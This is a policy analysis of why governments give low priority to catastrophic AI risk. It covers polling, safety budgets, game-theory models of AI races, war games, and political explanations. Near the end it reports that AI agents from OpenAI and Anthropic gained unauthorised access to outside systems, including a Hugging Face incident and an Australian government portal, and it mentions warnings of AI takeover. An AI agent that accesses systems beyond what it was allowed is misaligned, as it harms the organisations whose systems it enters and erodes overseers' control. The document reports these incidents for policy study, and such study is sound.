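Voters have only one vote in each race, however many issues worry them. A voter who worries about both AI and grocery prices pays for groceries every week, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults which threat was most likely to cause human extinction, and estimated that 42% of the population would choose nuclear war and 4% AI. The question was asked before most public discussion of AI risk, but the results show that people can acknowledge a danger and still rank it last.

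Voters also need a candidate who offers something different on AI. In AP-NORC's September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. A voter who thinks both candidates would handle AI equally badly has reason to choose between them on another issue.

Many people also have no settled opinion about the government's AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, only 2% of respondents were unsure whether they approved of Trump's performance as president, but 29% were unsure about his AI policy. A president has little reason to fear losing votes over a policy that so many voters are unsure about.

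*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public about extinction is unlikely to build a movement that demands action. This is a claim about persuasion and does not imply that the danger is small.

Senior congressional staff saw little voter demand for action on AI this spring. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), they named the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Staff were predicting voters' priorities, so the result does not show how worried they were themselves. The 6% also isn't directly comparable with AP-NORC's 35%, because staff could name only three issues.

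#### Signs that AI is rising

By contrast, in a poll by the British firm Public First, slightly more than one person in three named the development of AI as a leading worry for the coming five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. The poll, which GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. The five-year time frame may have raised AI's ranking by letting people set aside immediate worries such as this month's rent, but the result still suggests that concern about AI extends beyond specialists.

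The broadest ranking shows no such rise, but it predates this year's incidents and warnings. For *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. The top answers concerned the economy, work, governance and safety. The interviews ran from March to October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

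Three-quarters of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expect AI to become a more important political issue. Superintelligence may already be an important issue for some of them. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building it. However, people who oppose it in a poll may not change their vote because of it, and the election-day figures show little sign that they did.

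### What governments spend

Published budgets for AI safety are patchy and cover different years.

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| American safety institute | $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 |
| Canadian safety institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 |
| British AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Each year, as of 2025 |
| IAEA, regular budget | More than €400 million | Each year, mid-2020s |
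| Pentagon's request for AI | $1.8 billion | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Canadian programme for AI computing power | C$2 billion | Five years from 2024 |
| American companies' AI infrastructure | More than $300 billion | 2025 |

Britain probably has the best-funded AI safety institute, with more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission's AI Office has more than 125 employees, but they also promote AI and apply the whole EU AI Act, so only some of them study dangerous capabilities. The full cost of the UN's scientific panel, which relies partly on donors, is hard to establish.

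These sums are larger, relative to spending on nuclear inspection, than complaints of neglect suggest. The British institute alone costs about half as much as the IAEA's safeguards work, which takes roughly €150 million of the agency's regular budget. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff in all, and its inspectors have a legal right to enter nuclear sites in most countries, whereas the British institute tests models with the developers' consent. An AI inspectorate with similar rights would need a treaty more urgently than a much bigger budget.

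#### One ratio worked through

Canada's spending on AI safety and on AI promotion can be compared fairly because the government announced both together. Its C$2.4 billion AI package, presented in April 2024, included C$2 billion to give researchers and companies more computing power and C$50 million to create an AI safety institute.

50 million ÷ 2,400 million = 0.021, or about 2%

Canada promised 40 times as much money for computing power as for its AI safety institute. On its face, this suggests that the government cared far more about having AI than about making it safe.

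The 2% safety share of the package may be misleading. Computers cost more than people, and an institute can test a model without owning the machines that trained it. Some safety researchers will also use the new computing power. If they used a tenth of it, worth C$200 million, the safety share would rise to about 10%. Companies also pay for safety work, but they do not publish comparable figures. These factors could narrow the gap between safety and computing spending, but they would not close it.

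Comparisons with company spending give bigger ratios but are less informative. At the 2025 rate, American companies would spend as much on AI infrastructure in under three hours as the British institute's budget for a year, and their spending has risen since. But they are building data centres to earn revenue, and no government would try to match them. The Pentagon's request, 180 times what Congress gave the American institute a year earlier, is a better guide to a government's own choices. That comparison also has limits, because military AI includes tasks such as sorting satellite images and planning repairs, and a larger safety budget would not necessarily have to come out of military AI spending.

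### Counting speeches and debates

Leaders and legislators talk about AI much more than they used to. This year, 135 leaders raised concerns about it at the General Assembly, a number equal to 70% of the UN's member states, up from under 2% in 2017. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose about 21% from 2023 to 2024, to nine times the 2016 level.

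A keyword search is easy to repeat, but it counts a speech about school chatbots the same as one about human extinction. It would also count Trump's attack on global control as attention to AI. To measure attention to catastrophic risk, people would have to read the speeches and sort them by the danger discussed and the action proposed. Two readers should sort the same sample independently, because a phrase like "AI must serve humanity" could fit almost any category.

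The most useful count of national strategies would include only those that give a named body money or legal powers to deal with severe risks.

### How wide the gap looks

There is hardly a gap in speeches, since most leaders now mention AI. But speeches are the weakest measure, because leaders can mention AI without committing to anything, and the counts do not separate those who want limits from those who reject them. The gap is widest in budgets, from 40 to 1 in Canada's package to several thousand to 1 against company spending, but its size depends mostly on what is compared. The survey results are the firmest. Large majorities of Americans want oversight however the question is worded, and about six in ten people in the countries polled favour international rules. However, AI ranks far behind the economy as a reason to vote, so governments currently risk little in elections by ignoring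 those majorities.

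## What models of competition between states predict

A government can refuse to slow AI development because it expects its rival to continue, even if both the government and its voters fear a catastrophe. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when this refusal is rational.

### One race, two games

Suppose two countries can each race to build very powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 60. Otherwise, the country that wins the race scores 100 and the other scores 0. If only one country races, it always wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. If there is a catastrophe, both countries lose 400 points.

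If the risk of catastrophe is 8% with one racer and 15% with two, a lone racer can expect 100 − 0.08 × 400 = 68, which is better than the 60 from shared restraint. If the rival races, joining in gives 50 − 0.15 × 400 = −10. Holding back gives 0 − 0.08 × 400 = −32, because the country loses the race and still bears the 8% risk. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get −10 each instead of the 60 they would get from shared restraint, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

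Now raise the risks to 12% and 20%.

| Risk of catastrophe | Own choice | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% with one racer, 15% with two | Hold back | 60 | −32 |
| | Race | 68 | −10 |
| 12% with one racer, 20% with two | Hold back | 60 | −48 |
| | Race | 52 | −30 |

A country no longer gains by racing alone, so restraint is stable if each country trusts the other to hold back. But a country that expects its rival to race is still better off racing. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both race.

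The two countries are equally selfish in both games, and only the danger they believe they face changes. With these numbers, one game becomes the other when a lone racer's risk passes 10%. If one government believes the lower figures and the other the higher ones, both will race, because the worried government knows that its rival won't hold back. A scientific panel that brought their estimates into agreement could therefore change what they do, even if it had no power over either.

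In this example, better safety research could leave both countries worse off. If it cut the risks from 12% and 20% to 8% and 15%, racing alone would become tempting again, and two countries that had been holding back could end up with −10 each instead of 60.

#### How much trust restraint needs

In the riskier game, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 69% likely to do the same. If the payoff for losing the race is −100 points instead of 0, the game is still a stag hunt, but that threshold rises to about 89%.

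Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable because either side could so easily break out of it. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that even fairly small risks of catastrophe turn the race into a stag hunt. A 10% chance is enough if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The post also shows that the fear of losing does not turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. The fear still makes restraint harder to achieve, though, because it raises the amount of trust required.

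### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, set by chance, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its level of precautions, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster. The teams' enmity towards each other ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

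More enmity always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. Disaster is less likely when skill matters more than cutting corners. The surprising result concerns information. Take two teams with full enmity, and let skill range from 0 to 2. The formulas then give these risks of disaster:

- 0% if no team knows anybody's skill, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own skill
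- 42% if every team knows everyone's skill

A team that knows it is slightly behind can overtake the leader by dropping some precautions, so the leader has to drop some too. If the teams don't know who is ahead, neither can tell whether a small cut in precautions would change who wins. Halving the enmity between the teams lowers the 42% to 23%. Adding three teams raises the 0% to 60%.

This result is a better argument against publishing rankings of who leads than against letting rivals inspect each other. The teams in the model choose only once and cannot make agreements. They learn how strong a rival is, whereas an inspector would report whether the rival had kept a promise.

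### Models with repeated choices and monitoring

Later models let competitors watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit, so a firm that also cared about the public would find restraint easier.

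The outcome depends on the rate of disaster during a race. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety research moves at half the top speed of development. When the rate of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they may end up either racing or developing at the safe pace. Above 1, racing at top speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival does not.

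In the middle range, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace by threatening to race from then on if either speeds up. The threat works less well if firms can hide their newest models, since a firm that speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms can't sustain the safe pace if detection takes too long. Information makes restraint easier in their model because a firm can punish a rival it catches speeding up, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information increases the danger.

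At the lower risks in the worked example, a country that secretly races alone gains 8 points if it isn't discovered and loses 70 if its rival finds out in time to join the race on equal terms. Monitoring with just over a 10% chance of discovering the cheating in time would therefore deter it. In practice, monitoring would have to be better than that, because a rival that discovers the cheating late may never catch up.

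A sanction that took more than 8 points from a state that raced alone would also remove the temptation to race, as would a reward of more than 8 points for holding back. The ozone treaty used payments to bring in reluctant countries.

#### Two states and one finish line

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both bear an extra cost from accidents, misuse or war. Countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

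(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

where A is the value of getting AGI first, B the value of getting it second, c the shared cost, and x the chance that a country at normal pace beats one that accelerates. If being first is worth 100 more than being second and the slower country has a 20% chance, the left side is 30. Any shared cost below 30 leads to a race, and any cost above it gives a stag hunt.

Repeated dealings normally encourage cooperation, because a country that cheats risks losing the other side's cooperation later. But AGI arrives only once, and its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, provided that the normal pace of development brings good returns until then. Governments that wait until AGI looks close may therefore be more frightened but have less future cooperation to lose. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium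 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race as a series of games and is somewhat more hopeful, since risks that build up along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

#### When one country is ahead

Most of these examples treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lets one country lead and finds four possible situations:

- **Harmony:** both countries fear catastrophe so much that each would pause.
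- **Trust:** each would pause if it were sure of the other, as in the stag hunt.
- **Preemption:** both race because they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Subversion:** the leader would pause, but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and races.

Subversion is a problem for anyone who hopes that an American pause would lead China to pause too, because a pause by the leader can make racing more attractive to the follower. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute. The paper concedes that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argues that the room is growing as people come to see the danger as greater.

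*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, countries race however terrible the catastrophe would be, because staying out of the race would not protect them from it. The Lowy Institute published a plain version of the argument, which calls this the "suicide region". The logic holds in the worked example when the rival is certain to race and a second racer adds little risk. It fails when the rival would also stop, because then neither country would cause the catastrophe. For that reason, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, treating superintelligence as a trust problem in which the United States and China would both prefer that nobody build it.

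### Experiments and war games

Few researchers have tested these predictions on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 online participants as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won a prize but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

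The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Looking for other patterns afterwards, they found that players copied each other. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

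The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Being ahead made players significantly more careful in only one of the two fullest analyses, and that result was barely significant. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not test how people behave when one side's recklessness endangers everyone. The copying fits the stag hunt, in which expectations about the rival matter most, but the behavior of volunteers playing for small sums is weak evidence of how presidents would act.

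War games involve more suitable people but allow less control. The research organisation RAND runs two-hour exercises in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. By October 2025 it had run 52 of them across nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of the organisers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about a pandemic from an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, including senior officials. These exercises can show how American officials reason under pressure, but not whether two governments would restrain each other, because the participants all advise the same president.

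The game Intelligence Rising simulates the AI race, with separate teams for countries and companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players' choice is evidence of how quickly people turn to confrontation, but it was the moderator who decided that it made an invasion more likely.

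In 2022, the White House simulated an AI race with China at the request of Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser. The results are classified (*Did America just lose the AI race to China?*).

### What the models leave out

The models' conclusions depend on payoffs that are guesses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. But the AI Impacts survey showed that researchers' answers shift with the wording of the question, and a difference of a few percentage points can turn the worked example from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The models are therefore more useful for showing which beliefs matter than for predicting what the US or China will do.

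"Restraint" also means different things in different models. In RAND's model, countries that show restraint still build AGI, but more carefully, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is about a complete pause. So evidence that rivals could agree to build AGI more carefully is not evidence that they could agree to pause.

Companies do most AI development, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct it in their countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage claiming that the only real race to AGI is between companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model a race between companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In their model, when there are more than a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though each expects to be worse off by reaching AGI. Mergers, limits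 on resources or binding commitments can improve the outcome in some cases.

If the race is mainly between companies, the problem is easier to solve than it is in models of competition between states. No authority can punish both the United States and China for racing, but Congress can set the same rules for every American company. The rivalry with China would still limit how strict those rules could be, but it would not explain having no rules at all.

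### Is there a race at all?

Some critics think that American companies have exaggerated the race with China to avoid regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. A House Republican also said at a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence" (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

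The critics also doubt that China's government is trying to build AGI. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. It has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

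Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, make a different objection, which would hold even if China were trying hard. They argue that AI competition, unlike a race, continues after each advance, and that ideas leak to rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. If a lead is that short, the prize for winning is much smaller than most models assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether the winner could dominate the loser.

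But an argument can be true even if companies gain from it, and Transformer accepts that some people who make this one are sincere. Officials in the Biden administration had nothing to sell, yet they told Axios journalists in private that they judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning. A close Chinese competitor also puts pressure on Washington whether or not Beijing directs it, and Chinese companies are ambitious. The head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

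The objection to Arbel and Tokson is that AI may soon improve itself, and a lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking. They consider this possibility but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it. AI has taken over more of the leading companies' research since they wrote in May, which makes this expectation the weakest part of their case.

In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps argues that racing could be good for security because faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect the opposite in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength, and one that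 feared for its nuclear deterrent might strike early in a crisis.

On the evidence so far, American and Chinese companies are competing hard, but it is much less well established that their governments are racing each other to AGI. A false belief in such a race can start a real one, because in a stag hunt distrust alone is enough to make both sides race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before, and recommends that any American government project spend heavily on finding out how far China has got.

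## Political reasons for low priority

Many governments have put off inexpensive steps that need no foreign partner, such as hiring testers or making companies report serious incidents. Fear of a rival may explain why a government won't slow AI development, but it does not explain these delays, which more likely have causes inside the governments themselves.

### Experts who disagree

Experts disagree widely about how much AI matters, so ministers can choose the estimate that suits their budget. Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will affect almost 40% of the world's jobs, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that it will raise productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years. A finance ministry that believes Acemoglu has little reason to make AI a priority of any kind.

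The best argument for giving global control a low priority comes from researchers who do expect AI to transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but new drugs still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

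They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a treaty that restrained a few frontier developers might do little for safety, because dangerous abilities would spread anyway. A government could reasonably prefer to prepare for them, for example by repairing hospital software faster or improving its surveillance of new diseases. Kapoor and colleagues call such resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A country can build it without permission from the United States or China.

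Few governments can use this argument as an excuse, though. A government that accepted it would be spending heavily on resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues say is missing. Slow adoption also does not protect against a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about AI automating AI research rest partly on tests in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. They plan to repeat those tests with better models, so the result may change.

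Some politicians go much further than the sceptical experts. Roytburg reports that after Amodei's September essay, Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. Part of the left instead dismisses AI itself as hype, and people who hold that view are unlikely to campaign for a treaty on it. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the movement has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology.

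Disagreement among experts is a good reason to hesitate over a treaty, but it doesn't justify going without incident reports, which would help settle the disagreement.

### Growth and investment

AI investment brings data centres, jobs and tax revenue while a government is in office, but a government that helps prevent a catastrophe has nothing to show voters for it. Governments also fear that investors will move to a country with looser rules.

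The evidence for this explanation is good because governments have acted on it openly. Citing competitiveness, France and Germany lobbied to weaken the requirements for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate AI, then concentrated on attracting American investment, according to Chatham House. Many poorer countries depend on the United States or China for technology and prioritize access to it over making their own rules. Trump told the United Nations that he would not stifle AI's growth.

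Even so, the EU AI Act passed with duties for large models. France later brought leaders together for the Paris Declaration, and Germany joined the September call. But neither text threatened anyone's investment, so a government that supports safety only when it costs little could have signed both. The growth explanation is weakened by the fact that testing and incident reporting are cheap compared with building data centres. They probably wouldn't drive many investors away, but governments may still be afraid to take the risk.

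### Lobbying and campaign money

The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory cited by Chatham House. That total covers lobbying on all subjects, including advertising and competition law, and probably very little of it concerned an international agreement on AI.

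In the United States, the AI industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Leading the Future's initial commitments were at least five times that amount. Such a fund can influence policy without winning many races, because a legislator who sees it attack a colleague may quietly drop a bill, though this effect is almost impossible to measure.

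Lobbying has had some visible success. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's safety-testing bill in 2024 after technology companies campaigned against it. But he signed a narrower law the next year, and the U.S. Senate went against much of the industry when it rejected a ban on state AI rules by 99 votes to 1.

Lobbying explains the events of September 2026 even less well. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international cooperation, and Trump refused it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, called the fears overblown. Critics suspect the OpenAI and Anthropic heads of seeking rules that suit them, but if so, they have not succeeded. An industry this divided cannot dictate policy, but it can still block laws, because that takes less influence than passing them.

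### Elections, wars and leaders' time

Before the next election, an opponent can accuse a president of falling behind China, while the harm from moving too fast may appear years later, when somebody else is in charge. *THE COST OF STAYING AHEAD* (City Zero, 2026) makes this argument about the 2028 US presidential election. The argument is plausible, but it is inferred from politicians' incentives, and no official is on record as having reasoned this way.

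Politicians' short horizons also explain less if the danger is close. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. A politician who believed him would expect to face the consequences before 2028. Ignoring such a warning for electoral reasons makes sense only if they doubt it, so this explanation partly depends on the disagreement among experts.

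Wars also compete with AI for attention. Nearly twice as many American voters listed the Iran war among their most important issues as listed AI, and a president cannot postpone dealing with a war. But direct evidence that a war has pushed AI off a leader's agenda would have to come from diaries or the officials who prepare meetings, and little of it is public. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI, so a lack of meetings was not the obstacle. China has not offered binding limits, even though Xi faces no competitive election.

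### What ministries know

A ministry without technical staff cannot tell a serious warning from a sales pitch or draft a rule that a company's lawyers will respect. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2026 that agencies had trouble recruiting specialists who could judge AI contractors' proposals. According to City Zero, the GAO also found that agencies poorly understood some of the costs and did not share information systematically. The audit covered AI purchases, but officials who struggle to assess a product they are buying will find it harder to assess one that a company has not released.

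Chatham House finds the same weakness among regulators, who mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models and rely on what developers report. It adds that the diplomats who would have to negotiate an agreement are still largely unaware of what AI means for their work.

However, a shortage of experts can be a result of low priority as well as a cause, since a government that cared more about AI risk would pay for more of them. Britain has hired more than 100 technical staff for its institute but still has no law requiring companies to submit their models for testing. The US government's testing centre has changed its name a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Kornbluh complains that it is still inside the Commerce Department.

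### Less faith in multilateral bodies

Governments put little effort into negotiations they expect to fail. The United States has withdrawn from climate agreements, human rights bodies and the World Health Organization, and China is building up its own parallel organisations. The United Nations has also had to cut spending. It usually works by consensus, so Chatham House warns that talks on AI may produce only what the least willing member accepts. The recent Pandemic Agreement, for example, has no binding rules on important matters such as fair access to vaccines.

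Some governments have turned to coalitions based on what members can supply. The American-led "Pax Silica", for example, focuses on secure supply chains and economic advantage. Such a group could limit who gets chips, but it has no obvious place for China.

Distrust of the United Nations explains a government's choice of forum better than it explains inaction. The General Assembly set up the scientific panel by consensus, so member states have not entirely given up on the UN. A state that distrusts the UN can still pass laws at home, join a smaller group such as the Paris signatories, or talk directly to its rival, as the United States and China are doing.

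### Does it take a crisis?

Perhaps only a shock can overcome these pressures. Chatham House argued in March 2026 that rapid progress may become politically feasible only once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. In a crisis, leaders have to decide quickly, opponents find it harder to block them, and cooperation that looked impossible can become the obvious solution. The opportunity is temporary because attention shifts and opponents regain their influence.

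The paper's most successful case is the response to the 2007–08 financial crisis. All the major economies suffered at once, and experts understood how the trouble spread from bank to bank. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments created the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little say in the rules, although the crisis hurt them too.

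In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to such attacks, but little new international governance followed, because no institution had the authority to take charge.

COVID-19 was far worse than either but led to much less cooperation than its scale should have prompted, so the size of a disaster does not determine the response. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Governments argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

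Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, the major powers suffer alike, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist. It wants governments to draft agreements in advance, give safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and set up private channels between officials.

The three cases all begin with a crisis, so they cannot show how often governments act without one. The EU AI Act became law in 2024 without an AI disaster to prompt it. No sudden catastrophe prompted the 2016 amendment to the ozone treaty either, though it is one of the paper's own examples. Its draft had been ready for years before it had political support. The stronger claim, that great powers will accept burdensome limits on AI only after a crisis, remains untested.

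Waiting for a crisis is a poor strategy. If the first crisis were a complete loss of control over AI, governments might have no chance to write rules afterwards. If they blamed each other for the crisis, as they did over COVID-19, it could make the AI race worse.

### How governments responded to the incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The disclosures are a small test of the crisis argument.

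| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Attorneys general of 15 US states | Asked OpenAI to keep its records of the Hugging Face incident |
| 20 August | Alabama's attorney general | Demanded documents from OpenAI by subpoena |
| Early September | California's attorney general | Announced an investigation |
| 21 September | A group of governments led by Finland and Norway | Published the call for control of frontier AI |
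| 24 September | Australia's prime minister | Raised concern about an OpenAI agent's access to a government portal |
| 30 September | California's attorney general | Issued a subpoena to OpenAI |
| By 14 October | The European Commission's AI Office | Sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |

The first 15 state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, acted within about a month of OpenAI's disclosure in July. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer protection and privacy statutes, according to a letter Dempsey quotes in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. They could move quickly because those laws already existed. Dempsey also lists the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, among the bodies that opened investigations. He warns that much of the wider flurry of lawsuits,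 bills and task forces "may be churn".

The European case also depended on existing powers. The AI Office had been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on large models only since August, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as the first test of those rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had already reviewed the two companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient.

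Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, when an agent in training may do harm. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies might not have to report future ones.

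Australia's response shows how a lack of prompt reporting can delay government action. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke about it publicly 14 weeks later, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). The portal held aggregate statistics, but a delay that long could have been serious if it had held medical records.

The incidents changed little at the top of the American government. Trump continued to reject limits on the technology, and said in China in November that the United States opposed "anything to control" it. Kornbluh writes that in late November he threatened to use a federal agency to make "Super Intelligence" the technology's compulsory name. OpenAI went further than the White House. It paused the training of its most advanced models on 26 September and then delayed a new model.

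China had less to investigate because the companies were American. It agreed to the incident channel with Washington in September, but the two governments had been planning their AI dialogue since May, before the disclosures.

The result fits Chatham House's conditions fairly well. There was no agreement on the problem, since critics of the industry blamed poor security at the companies while others saw early signs of AI escaping human control. The harm was limited and fell unevenly on the major powers. Prosecutors and the AI Office used the powers they had, but no international body had any, so the international response was a call and a declaration. WannaCry had similarly changed British practice but not international rules. The incidents may have helped bring about the call and the declaration, though leaders would have met at the United Nations in September anyway.

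### Which explanations hold up best

The factors below are ordered by the strength of the evidence that each one lowers the priority of AI risk. Showing that effect is harder than showing that the factor exists.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Middle powers that signed calls | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Growth and investment | Governments' own words, and the French and German lobbying on the AI Act | Strong fit | Strong fit |
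| 2. Distrust of multilateral bodies | American withdrawals and Trump's speeches | Weak fit | Strong fit for treaties, weak for domestic law |
| 3. Weak technical knowledge | Audits and regulators' reliance on companies | Good fit, less so for Britain | Partial fit |
| 4. Expert disagreement | Trump's "hoax" remark, and serious researchers who expect slower effects | Weak fit, since they signed texts that accept the danger | Good fit |
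| 5. Lobbying and campaign money | Large sums, and a few bills that companies helped to stop | Some fit in Europe | Good fit in Congress, doubtful for the president |
| 6. Elections and rival crises | Mostly inference from incentives | Uncertain | Uncertain |

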